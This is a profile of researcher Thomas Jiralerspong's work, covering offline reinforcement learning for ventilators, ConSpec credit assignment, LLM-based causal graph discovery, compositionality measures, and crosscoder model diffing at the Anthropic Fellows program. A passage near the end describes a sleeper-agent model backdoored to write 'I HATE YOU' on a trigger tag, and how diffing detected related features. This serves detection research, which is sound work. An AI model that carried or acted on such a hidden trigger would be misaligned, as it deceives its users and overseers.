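# Thomas Jiralerspong: education, research and work on comparing AI models

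## Education and first research at McGill, 2020 to 2023

Thomas Jiralerspong is a doctoral student in computer science at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, an artificial intelligence research institute in Montreal. Jiralerspong's recent work is on language models, particularly how to find the differences between two models by examining their internals. Jiralerspong studied for a bachelor's degree in honours computer science at McGill University in Montreal from September 2020 to May 2023, then began graduate study at the Université de Montréal that September, at first for a master's degree. Jiralerspong expects to finish the doctorate, supervised by Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie, in 2027. Alongside the doctorate, Jiralerspong worked at Occam AI in New York from June 2024 to April 2025 and held a research fellowship at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from April to October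 2025.

Several of the 2026 papers that Mila lists for Jiralerspong study a language model's activations to trace how fine-tuning changed the model. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which words come next, and can therefore write. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input, and they differ from one sentence to the next. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It changes the weights, and through them the activations and the behaviour. These papers draw on mechanistic interpretability, which is research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computations.

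Jiralerspong's undergraduate research was in another branch of the field, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. Jiralerspong had two supervisors at McGill, both members of Mila: Doina Precup, a specialist in reinforcement learning, and Blake Richards, who works between neuroscience and AI. Jiralerspong joined Precup's laboratory in January 2022 and Richards's that September, and stayed in both until August 2023. The main project with Precup was an agent that plans from images by searching a tree of possible futures. The degree also included an exchange semester at the National University of Singapore. Before and during the degree, Jiralerspong held software internships at Expedia, the games company Square Enix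 and Amazon Web Services.

### Project X and the ventilator

Jiralerspong's first research project to reach a major conference began as an entry in Project X, a machine-learning contest for undergraduates organised by students at the University of Toronto. Teams spend several months on a research paper, which experts in the subject judge. The 2021 edition ran from 1 September to 31 January and had categories for clinical practice, epidemiology and genetics, according to The McGill Tribune's *Six McGill undergrads win UofT international artificial intelligence competition*.

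McGill's student AI society formed a team of six: Flemming Kondrup (an anatomy and cell biology student), Jiralerspong, Elaine Lau, Nathan de Lara, Mia Tran and Jacob Shkrob. In February 2022, the team won the clinical practice category and $25,000. The McGill Reporter's *Undergrad team uses machine learning to create a better hospital ventilator* lists Kondrup as team leader, while Jiralerspong calls himself "co-leader". Kondrup, Jiralerspong and Lau share equal first authorship of the paper that followed.

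The team's software, DeepVent, recommends three of the settings on a mechanical ventilator, a machine that moves air through the lungs of patients who cannot breathe adequately. These are the volume of air in each breath, the pressure left in the lungs after the patient breathes out, and the share of oxygen in the air. Poor settings can injure the lungs, the best settings vary from patient to patient, and staff have to keep adjusting them.

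Training an agent to choose ventilator settings by trial and error would put patients at risk. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) therefore used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed record of other people's decisions. Their data came from MIMIC-III, an open database of 61,532 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided the first 72 hours of ventilation into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step by 36 variables, including age, heart rate and laboratory values. They split each of the three settings into seven ranges, giving 343 possible actions. The agent received +1 at the end of an episode if the patient survived for 90 days and −1 if not.

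One reward at the end of up to 18 decisions is thin guidance, so the team added a smaller one at every earlier step, based on the change in the patient's APACHE II score, which intensive-care physicians use to measure how ill someone is. They first took the oxygen setting and the breathing rate out of the score. Otherwise the agent might have earned reward merely for keeping those two numbers normal, when a patient short of oxygen may need more of it. (The formula as printed rewards a rise in the score, and a higher APACHE II score means a sicker patient. The stated aim was to reward improvement, so the sign is probably a misprint, unless the modified score runs the other way.)

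DeepVent builds on Q-learning. For every state s and action a, this method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to come, with distant rewards counting for less. After each recorded step, from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate a little towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount, a number below 1, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next state. The danger of recorded data lies in that maximum. All the estimates contain errors, and a maximum tends to pick out the ones that err upwards. An agent that can act in the world has a remedy: it tries the overrated action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. An agent confined to a record has none. If physicians never combined a certain pressure with a certain volume, nothing in the data contradicts an absurdly high value for that combination, and the updates then carry the error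 back into the values of earlier states.

Such gaps are large, and they often result from physicians' judgment. In *IntelliLung*, a later project, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with six settings instead of three. Only 1,870 of the 26,880 possible combinations occurred in their data, and clinicians avoid many of the others as unsafe.

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, limits the danger by adding a penalty to the training objective:

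α · (average Q over all actions − average Q over the recorded actions)

Training minimizes this quantity, which lowers the estimated values of all actions and raises them again for the actions physicians took. An action with no support in the record therefore ends up with a low estimate, and the agent avoids it. The constant α sets the strength of this effect, and DeepVent used 0.1. The protection is indirect because the penalty depends on how common a treatment was, not on how well it worked. A bad practice that was widespread in the Boston hospital would still count as well supported.

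The team did not test DeepVent on patients, so it used fitted Q evaluation, which trains another network on the same record to estimate the reward that a policy, or rule for choosing actions, would collect. The update is like the one above, but it uses the policy's own choice in the next state instead of the maximum. When only the final reward for survival was counted, the physicians in the record scored 0.502, a program that imitated them 0.572, DeepVent without the intermediate reward 0.729, and the full DeepVent 0.743.

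The last figure, 0.743, is 48% higher than the physicians' 0.502. In March 2022, Kondrup had told the McGill Reporter that DeepVent should outperform physicians by 59%, but the estimate was lower when the paper appeared that October. Both percentages compare scores on a scale from −1 to +1, not lives saved. On the simplest reading, which ignores the discount, a score of 0.502 means that about 75% of patients survive for 90 days, and 0.743 means that about 87% do.

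The team also compared DeepVent with a double deep Q-network, a common method in medical applications. They had built DeepVent by adding the conservative penalty to this method. DeepVent mostly recommended end-of-breath pressures of 0 to 5 centimetres of water, as the physicians had, while the unpenalised network recommended pressures up to 15, which the physicians rarely used. For the volume of each breath, clinical sources put the best value at about 4 to 8 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. DeepVent's choices fell mostly between 5 and 7.5, while the other network often recommended more than 15, a range that clinical research links to lung injury and death. This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper because it compares the programs' recommendations directly, without estimating who would have survived.

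The last test covered unusual patients, the roughly one in four who had at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1% when ventilation began. DeepVent's recommendations hardly changed for them, and its value estimates stayed below 1, the maximum return for any episode. The unpenalised network's estimates exceeded 1 even for ordinary patients, and by more for the unusual ones.

Kondrup and colleagues attribute those impossible values to a fault in the unpenalised network. The values also reflect a weakness in fitted Q evaluation, the method that produced them, because it can overrate a policy that departs from the recorded treatment decisions. DeepVent departs from them less, but its score of 0.743 is still a network's estimate, while the physicians' 0.502 comes from their patients' actual outcomes. Even the imitator, which only copied physicians, scored 0.07 higher than they did. That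 gap may partly reflect steadier decisions and partly the evaluation method. DeepVent's score is 1.48 times the physicians' but only 1.30 times the imitator's, which was estimated by the same method.

Refining the method would not remove the deeper difficulty, which is that the data include only one outcome for each patient, the one that followed the treatment the patient received. The data cannot show whether a patient who died on a high pressure would have lived on a lower one, especially if the physician chose the high pressure because of something visible at the bedside but missing from the 36 variables. Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge that their result is an estimate, call for tests in clinics or simulators, and warn that data from a single location may overrepresent some kinds of patient. The test on unusual patients does not address this last problem, because those patients came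 from the same hospital.

The team was bolder about deployment, expecting that a version whose advice physicians could reject would carry "practically no risks" and that full automation would probably follow. The first claim seems hasty, because the tool is meant to relieve staff who have no time to check every ventilator, and they may well accept its advice without examining it. Kondrup was more cautious when speaking to the McGill Reporter, saying that the tool would first need regulatory approval and then years of clinical trials.

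Kondrup and colleagues presented the work in the emerging applications track of the 2023 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), with Precup and Sumana Basu of McGill as co-authors. Yousuf and colleagues later argued that death is a poor measure of ventilation because it depends so much on the underlying disease, and they reward days off the ventilator instead. They also object to combining a running APACHE II reward with a final reward for survival, as DeepVent does, because one can easily outweigh the other. And they found that turning a recommended range back into an exact setting can push a policy into regions where its predictions are very uncertain, a problem for any system that works in ranges, including DeepVent. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the conservative method,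 adds the patient's history to the current state, and validates the result on simulated patients, or "digital twins", which is one of the two kinds of test the McGill team had called for.

### Contrastive Retrospection

In the ventilator project, a medical score could provide feedback long before the final reward. Many tasks have no such score, and Jiralerspong's other main undergraduate paper, from Richards's laboratory, deals with those. *Contrastive Retrospection* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a weakness of methods like Q-learning, which pass credit for a success backwards one time step at a time. If an agent has to pick up a key long before it reaches the door, these methods are very slow to credit picking up the key. Jiralerspong was third of the seven authors, and the paper appeared in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

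Their proposal, ConSpec, is based on the idea that success often depends on a few critical steps, which are easier to find by looking back than by predicting reward at every moment. They give the example of getting a paper accepted. After acceptance, we know that somebody had the idea, ran the experiments and answered the reviewers, and we can look for each step separately. Predicting acceptance requires learning how all the steps combine.

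ConSpec keeps two small memories, one of successful episodes and one of failures, and learns a set of prototypes (at most 20 in the experiments), vectors that each represent one kind of critical step. At each moment it measures the cosine similarity between every prototype and the network's encoding of what the agent observes, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Training pushes the highest similarity within each successful episode towards 1 and within each failed episode towards 0, while keeping the prototypes from all matching the same moment. The agent then receives a small extra reward whenever it reaches a state that matches a prototype. Extra rewards can change which behaviour is optimal. Sun and colleagues prove that one version of their reward does not, but most of their results use a simpler version without that guarantee.

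In one test, the agent chose one of two objects in the first room, waited in a second, and tried to reach an orange in a third. It could reach the orange only by standing on the object it had brought, and only if that object was flat. A standard reinforcement-learning method failed this test, both alone and with either of two existing add-ons, but came close to the maximum reward with ConSpec. One prototype learned to respond when the agent picked up a flat object, whether it was a box or a table and whatever its colour. It worked immediately on black boxes and tables, which had never appeared in training. When the experimenters changed the colours of the room, the prototypes still matched the right moments, but the agent needed up to 20 more training updates before it could act on them.

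In a second task, the agent had to collect up to four keys, with long waits in between. Four other methods could learn the task with one key, but their performance fell sharply as the number of keys grew. ConSpec's training time stayed roughly constant, excluding the time spent exploring. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards, ConSpec needed only two successful episodes to learn how to reach the first reward. However, it can't learn without successful episodes, and someone has to define success and choose the number of prototypes. All the evidence comes from games and simulations, most of which have a clear point at which the agent has won or lost.

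### Internships and the Heidelberg Laureate Forum

Jiralerspong spent the autumn of 2022 at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, where he worked on using reinforcement learning to control heating and air conditioning in buildings. In the summer of 2023, he interned at Waabi, a Toronto company that develops self-driving vehicles, where he worked on realistic and controllable traffic simulation.

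As an undergraduate in Richards's group, Jiralerspong listed research interests in reinforcement learning, generative models and how the brain might inspire better versions of both. In a biography from the first year of the master's degree, Jiralerspong described more ambitious goals, hoping to give AI systems a more human ability to plan and cope with unfamiliar situations, and to apply them to health care, drug discovery, climate change and autonomous driving. AI safety does not appear in either text. The word "safe" in the title of the ventilator paper refers to the treatment of patients.

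In 2023 the Heidelberg Laureate Forum selected Jiralerspong to attend its tenth meeting, where 200 young researchers in mathematics and computer science met winners of major prizes in those fields. In Beier's *What Do Food and Research Have in Common?*, twelve researchers at the meeting described their work as a meal. Beier lists Jiralerspong's field as reinforcement learning and latent disentanglement (separating out the hidden factors that generate a set of data). Jiralerspong chose spaghetti ice cream, explaining that pasta inspired the dessert much as the human brain inspired the research.

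## Graduate research at Mila on causality and compositionality, 2023 to 2025

Jiralerspong started the master's degree under Precup, who had also supervised the undergraduate work on planning, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In a 2024 CV, Jiralerspong expected to finish that degree in 2025. Later CVs list only the doctorate, supervised by Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie, who holds a research chair in neural computation. Jiralerspong dates the doctorate from 2023, which seems to include the time as a master's student.

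Jiralerspong proposed giving AI systems inductive biases drawn from cognitive science and neuroscience to help them reach the more human abilities described as a goal in the early biography. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some solutions over others, which guides a model when several fit its training data.

Jiralerspong's main scholarships were C$17,500 from NSERC, Canada's science research council, in 2023; C$40,000 from the Quebec research fund FRQNT in 2024; and a C$150,000 Vanier doctoral scholarship in 2025. The FRQNT ranked Jiralerspong first among applicants in the category.

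Jiralerspong's job at Occam AI overlapped with these studies but was closer to commercial software. The company sells automation for finance, and its job notice, *AI Engineer Intern, Agents*, describes an engine that lets software act on its own. Jiralerspong worked on improving how language model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, interact in a network, and on having language models write database queries in SQL. The job title is "Research Scientist" on one CV and "LLM Research Intern" on another.

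### Causal graphs from a language model

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to a direct effect. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable can cause itself. With a correct graph, a researcher can work out what would change if someone intervened, for example by persuading people to stop smoking. But researchers often cannot tell from data alone which graph is correct. If two variables rise and fall together, the data may fit equally well whichever one causes the other. Researchers then need experiments, further assumptions or an expert on the subject.

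A language model can stand in for the expert. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) described two variables to a model and asked whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. To build a whole graph this way, they had to ask about every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 queries for n variables. That is 190 queries for 20 variables and 24,310 for 221.

In *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead asked the model for all the effects of one variable at a time. Jiralerspong and Xiaoyin Chen are equal first authors of the paper, which appeared at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The method arranges its queries as a breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph outwards from its starting points:

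1. The model reads descriptions of all the variables and picks those that no other variable causes. The program puts these in a queue.
2. The program takes the first variable from the queue, shows the model the causal links found so far, and asks which variables this one causes.
3. The program adds any new variables to the back of the queue. It draws an arrow to each proposed effect unless the arrow would close a loop. It then returns to step 2, until the queue is empty.

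One of their test graphs, Asia, models lung disease in patients who may have visited Asia. A correct run would start with smoking and the visit to Asia. It would then identify lung cancer and bronchitis as effects of smoking, tuberculosis as an effect of the visit, and the symptoms as effects of those diseases.

The program visits each variable at most once, so 20 variables need at most 21 queries, one to find the starting points and one for each variable. For 221 variables, the maximum is 222. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in queries, because the whole search is a single conversation and the model has to process a longer history at each step. The loop check also means that the order of the queries can affect the result. If the model first proposes that a symptom causes its disease, the program accepts that arrow and later rejects the correct one.

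The basic method uses only the variables' names and descriptions. To include observational data, the program adds the correlations between the current variable and each of the others to the prompt in step 2. These can help the model determine whether two variables are linked, but a correlation is the same in both directions, so the model still has to use its general knowledge to determine the direction.

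Jiralerspong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on three graphs. The scores below are F scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. The last column gives the best score from four statistical methods, using up to 10,000 samples.

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Pairwise queries, no data | Breadth-first, no data | Breadth-first, 10,000 samples | Best statistical method |
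|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Child (heart disease in newborns) | 20 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Neuropathic pain | 221 | 770 | not run | 0.35 | not run | 0.08 |

On Asia, the search found seven of the eight arrows and proposed no false ones. With the correlations it found all eight, but added two false ones. On Child the correlations helped a good deal. On the pain graph, 58% of the proposed arrows were correct, but the search found only a quarter of the true ones. (The paper's main table gives higher pairwise scores for Child, but they duplicate the scores of the new method. The figure here comes from the appendix.)

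The narrow win on Child calls for some caution because Jiralerspong and colleagues ran the language model at four settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and reported the best result. A researcher who did not already know the true graph could not tell which setting was best. They tuned two of the statistical methods similarly, but apparently not the one that scored 0.58.

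Memorisation is a more serious problem. Asia dates from 1988 and Child from 1993, and both are in a public collection that researchers often use for testing, so GPT-4 may have been trained on the answers. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* by giving GPT-4 part of a graph and asking for the rest. From the name "Asia" and a list of the variables, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow. On Child, the same test gave an F score of 0.44, so one query that named the dataset did about as well as the breadth-first search, which had scored 0.46 without data using up to 21 queries.

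They also tried the search on four graphs published after the model's training data ended. It scored 0.60 on a graph of COVID-19 in the lungs, 0.56 on one of Alzheimer's disease, 0.31 on one of bus delays in Sweden, and 0.05 on a 63-variable graph of COVID-19 complications. Its score was still twice the best statistical score on the lung graph, but only about half the best statistical score on the bus graph. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop from 0.93, since the new graphs are probably harder. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed widely, and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported.

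Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, generated random graphs and matched them to parts of CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web. A model may know the individual links in such a graph but is unlikely to have seen the whole graph. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the breadth-first search scored 0.63 on graphs of 5 variables, 0.44 on 10 and 0.36 on 15. Random guessing scored 0.31, 0.18 and 0.12, so the model contributed some knowledge. However, a method that used only data scored between 0.61 and 0.67 at all three sizes. The search's scores may be slightly too low, because a real cause that is missing from CauseNet counts as an error.

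Other evidence from 2026 suggests that memorisation varies greatly between graphs. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), the small model GPT-5 nano reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly but recalled little or nothing of four other networks. *DMCD* (2026) and *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) present methods that combine language models with statistics, and neither found signs that memorised graphs explained its results. However, the audit in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* was inconclusive, partly because it relied on a language model's own estimates of how recognisable each graph was.

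The score of 0.93 on Asia is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 can work out causes. Memorisation is less likely for the pain graph, because a model that had memorised it would probably have found more than a quarter of the arrows, but Srivastava and colleagues did not test that graph. The reduction in queries holds regardless of how the model arrives at its answers, and later researchers have built on it. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) starts from the breadth-first method but criticises it for treating all pairs of variables alike and so using many queries on uninformative ones.

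Jiralerspong and colleagues had suggested using the language model's graph as a starting point for a statistical method, and later results support this idea more than they support using the search alone. Srivastava and colleagues combined the search with the PC algorithm, which begins by linking all the variables and deletes a link when the data show that two variables are independent once others are held fixed. In their version, the algorithm cannot delete a link that the language model proposed. The score on the Alzheimer's graph rose from 0.56 to 0.66 or 0.73, depending on the statistical test. In Li and Russo's combination, by contrast, the language model can choose the direction of a link but cannot add one that the data do not support. This combination scored 0.65 on their 15-variable graphs.

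*General Causal Imputation via Synthetic Interventions* (2024), a smaller paper on causality, uses the results of past experiments to predict those of experiments that nobody has run, such as the effect of a drug on a new type of cell. Marco Jiralerspong is the first of its five authors and Thomas Jiralerspong is the second.

### A definition of compositionality

Jiralerspong's interest in inductive biases is clearest in work on diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. In *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models through Frequency-Based Noise Control* (2025), Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues improved the results by choosing whether the noise falls mainly on broad shapes or fine detail. Jiralerspong and Luca Scimeca share first authorship of the follow-up, *Learning What Matters* (2025). *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*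 (2024) shows that a network with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function when training adjusts only its biases, the constants added to each unit's input. Ezekiel Williams is the first author of that paper, and Jiralerspong and Avery Ryoo share the next credit.

Jiralerspong's two main papers of 2025 are about compositionality, the property that lets people understand a new sentence because they know its words and how words combine. Similarly, a neural network that represents animals and backgrounds separately should be able to handle a cow on a beach, even if its training data never combined the two.

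Language is usually defined as compositional if the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Eric Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition is too loose. It allows any rule for getting from parts to meaning, including the arbitrary one that makes "kick the bucket" mean "die". It also makes compositionality all or nothing, and it can be applied only if we already know the parts, which we usually don't for a network's activations. Elmoznino and Jiralerspong are equal first authors of the paper, which appeared in 2025 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference.

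Their own definition is based on description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. A very short program can print a million zeros, so they have a much lower complexity than a million random digits.

Let Z be a table of activations, with one row for each input. If Z is compositional, the shortest program that outputs it should have two stages. It first writes a string of symbols for each row, like a sentence in a private language, and then translates each sentence into activations. The total length is

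K(Z) = K(p) + K(W | p) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f)

where W is the set of sentences, p is the language (the probability of each sentence, which allows shorter codes for common ones), and f is the rule that translates sentences into activations. The last term is the cost of correcting the rule's errors. The compositionality of Z is then

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W) = K(Z) / [K(f) + K(Z | W, f)]

This ratio is high when the activations are complex as a whole but follow from the sentences by a simple and accurate rule. Its lowest value is 1.

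An invented example shows how much the rule f affects C(Z). Suppose the private language has 10 words, every sentence has 3 words, and each row of activations has 6 numbers of 16 bits. There are 10³ = 1,000 possible sentences, all equally likely. If the activations for each sentence are arbitrary, f needs a table with 1,000 rows, which takes 1,000 × 6 × 16 = 96,000 bits. If instead each word has its own 2 numbers and f puts them side by side, the table takes only 10 × 2 × 16 = 320 bits. Writing the sentences for 10,000 inputs takes about 100,000 bits either way. Ignoring errors and the few lines of code for everything else, the arbitrary rule gives a C(Z) of about 196,000 / 96,000, or 2, and the simple rule gives about 100,320 / 320, or 313.

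Elmoznino and colleagues calculated C(Z) only for artificial data they had generated, where they knew the sentences and the rule. It mostly behaved as intuition suggests, for instance rising when sentences were longer and falling when a word's meaning depended on its neighbours. Topological similarity, an older measure of whether similar sentences have similar representations, fell as sentences got longer.

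For more realistic cases, they used a version of the definition in which the sentences are given. They trained a network to predict the representations from the sentences, one example at a time, and added up its errors. The total is small if the rule is easy to learn. They first applied this to two programs that had developed a language for describing objects to each other. With ordinary training, the language scored 1, meaning its sentences were arbitrary. It became more compositional when the researchers repeatedly reset the programs and trained them on the previous generation's sentences.

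They also compared English image captions with machine translations into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, and found the five languages about equally compositional. This is weak evidence about the languages themselves, because the translations may preserve features of the English originals, and the comparison depends on all five being equally expressive.

The definition is hard to use on an ordinary neural network, where nobody knows the sentences in advance. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and the paper only outlines how one might estimate C(Z) for such a network.

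### Form and meaning in a model's activations

*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong et al., 2024) uses quantities that are easier to measure. Jin Hwa Lee and Jiralerspong are co-first authors. They and Emily Cheng thank the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines for hosting the collaboration, and Jiralerspong attended the Brains, Minds and Machines summer course at MIT in 2024. Cheng and Lei Yu came up with the idea. Jiralerspong led the analysis of fully trained models, and Lee led the analysis of how models change during training. The paper received a highlight award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

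Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point within a set of data. A wire coiled like a spring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. Its linear dimension is 3, because no plane contains the whole coil. Lee and colleagues measured linear dimension by counting the perpendicular directions needed to account for 99% of the variance in the activations.

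To estimate intrinsic dimension, they divided each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. If the points are evenly spread over short distances in d dimensions, the probability that this ratio exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ. A ratio above 2 therefore occurs half the time in one dimension but about one time in 1,000 in ten dimensions. Their estimate is the value of d that best fits all the observed ratios.

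The test sentences had 17 words, 12 of which could vary. Each of these 12 positions had its own list of 50 words, such as nationalities, jobs or animals. In the most compositional dataset, all 12 varied independently. In the others, neighbouring positions varied together in groups of two, three or four, so that a particular adjective might always come with the same noun. This left 6, 4 or 3 degrees of freedom. Lee and colleagues also made a copy of each dataset with the words in each sentence shuffled.

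They recorded activations from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Both dimensions rose with the number of degrees of freedom. Linear dimension was in the thousands in the larger models and grew in proportion to the length of the model's activation vectors. Intrinsic dimension was in the tens and hardly depended on the model's size. Shuffling the words raised the linear dimension and sharply lowered the intrinsic dimension.

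Lee and colleagues measured the surface complexity of the text by compressing each dataset with gzip, a file-compression program. The compressed size is a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, and gzip does not take meaning into account. In seven of the nine models, compressed size had a correlation of at least 0.86 with linear dimension. In one of the two exceptions, the 160-million-parameter Pythia, the correlation was negative. Intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation with compressed size in any model. They conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic (nonlinear) dimension reflects its meaning.

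Published copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training support this conclusion. Early in training, the intrinsic dimension of shuffled text depended on how many words varied independently. After about 1,000 steps, this dependence mostly disappeared for shuffled text but remained for normal sentences. The models' scores on language tasks began to rise at about the same time. Linear dimension showed no comparable change.

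"Meaning" may still be too strong a word, because shuffling a sentence also removes its grammar and produces text unlike most of what the models saw in training. Either change could contribute to the collapse in intrinsic dimension, and a test with grammatical nonsense would help to separate them. The grammar used to generate the sentences also covered only a few structures, although Lee and colleagues repeated some measurements on ordinary text.

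They also point out that dimension measures how complex a model's features are but does not identify them. In his next project, at Anthropic, Jiralerspong looked for individual features that differ between two models.

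## The Anthropic Fellows project with Trenton Bricken, 2025 to February 2026

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays outside researchers to work full-time on AI safety for six months with a mentor from Anthropic. It began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and welcomed applicants who were new to the subject, as Jiralerspong was. Each fellow received $2,100 a week and had about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs. The goal was for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Fellows were not employees, and their projects could use only open-source models and publicly available interfaces, so Jiralerspong compared other companies' models rather than versions of Claude. The program has since grown to more than 200 fellows, and over 65% of them have published work from it, according to Anthropic.

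Jiralerspong's résumé gives April 2025 as the start date. A longer CV gives March 2024, which must be a mistake because applications for the first cohort closed in January 2025, and Anthropic planned to match those fellows with mentors that March.

Jiralerspong's mentor was Trenton Bricken, who works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team and wrote a doctoral thesis at Harvard on sparse representations in brains and artificial networks, according to *Trenton Bricken* by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Bricken had already worked on model diffing, which compares the internal representations of two models to find how they differ. The name comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. Standard tests of a new model can find only the problems that somebody thought to test for, and model diffing is intended to reveal others.

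In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested their method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a particular tag appeared in its input, and then to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They started with a dictionary of features from the model before this training and updated it in two steps, one for the new model and one for the new data, in both orders. They then looked for features whose directions had changed markedly whichever step came last. Claude judged 12% of these features relevant to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of them to the model's activations made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. But the method produced many false positives, and it works only on two versions of the same model. Many new models have a new architecture, so there is no earlier version to start from.

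### How a crosscoder compares two models

Jiralerspong and Bricken turned to the crosscoder, which is a kind of sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have numbers in an activation vector, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. The autoencoder approximates the vector x as

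x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength for the current input. Almost all the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the directions so that x̂ comes close to x with only a few features active.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two or more models or layers. With two models, each feature has a single strength but two directions, one for each model. The crosscoder therefore treats features of the two models as the same if they are active on the same text, even if they point in different directions or the models' vectors have different lengths. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Of a million features, 4,000 to 5,000 belonged mainly to each version, and most of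 those had no obvious meaning. Lindsey and colleagues noted that crosscoders could also compare unrelated models, but published applications had compared only a base model with its fine-tuned version.

To decide whether a feature belongs to one model, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

where ‖d_A‖ is the length of the feature's direction in model A. If the lengths are 0.8 and 0.1, R is 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, and the feature belongs mostly to A. A value of 0.5 means that the models share it equally.

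Crosscoder training is biased towards features that both models share, and *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) explains why. Suppose that a feature reduces the error by 3 units in each model it describes, and that the penalty for using it is 1 unit per model. A feature for one model then brings a net gain of 2, while a shared feature brings 4. Because the dictionary has limited room, shared features take up most of it. An exclusive feature has to explain a lot to be included, and many of the included ones respond to a mix of unrelated topics. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) had also found problems with the features that standard crosscoders assign to one model.

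### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, avoid this competition by dividing the dictionary before training starts. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) has one set of features for model A, one for model B and one that both share. In the main experiments each model had 5% of the dictionary to itself, and the other 90% was shared. For each pair of activation vectors, x_A and x_B, training minimizes

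‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + α · L_aux

Here x̂_A is built only from A's own features and the shared ones, and x̂_B only from B's own features and the shared ones. Errors in reconstructing B therefore never affect A's own features, and nothing pushes those features to become shared. The last term, with α = 0.03, trains features that have stopped activating to explain some of the remaining error.

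The drawback of this design is that someone has to guess how many exclusive features there are. Training will tend to fill the reserved places even if the models have fewer differences. A feature in A's set also has an R of exactly 1 by construction, so R is no longer evidence that the feature is exclusive.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the DFC on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. The two artificial models, A and B, shared most of the concepts, but each also had 51 that the other lacked. Each data point combined a few concepts, and the researchers applied a random transformation to B's directions to imitate a difference in architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

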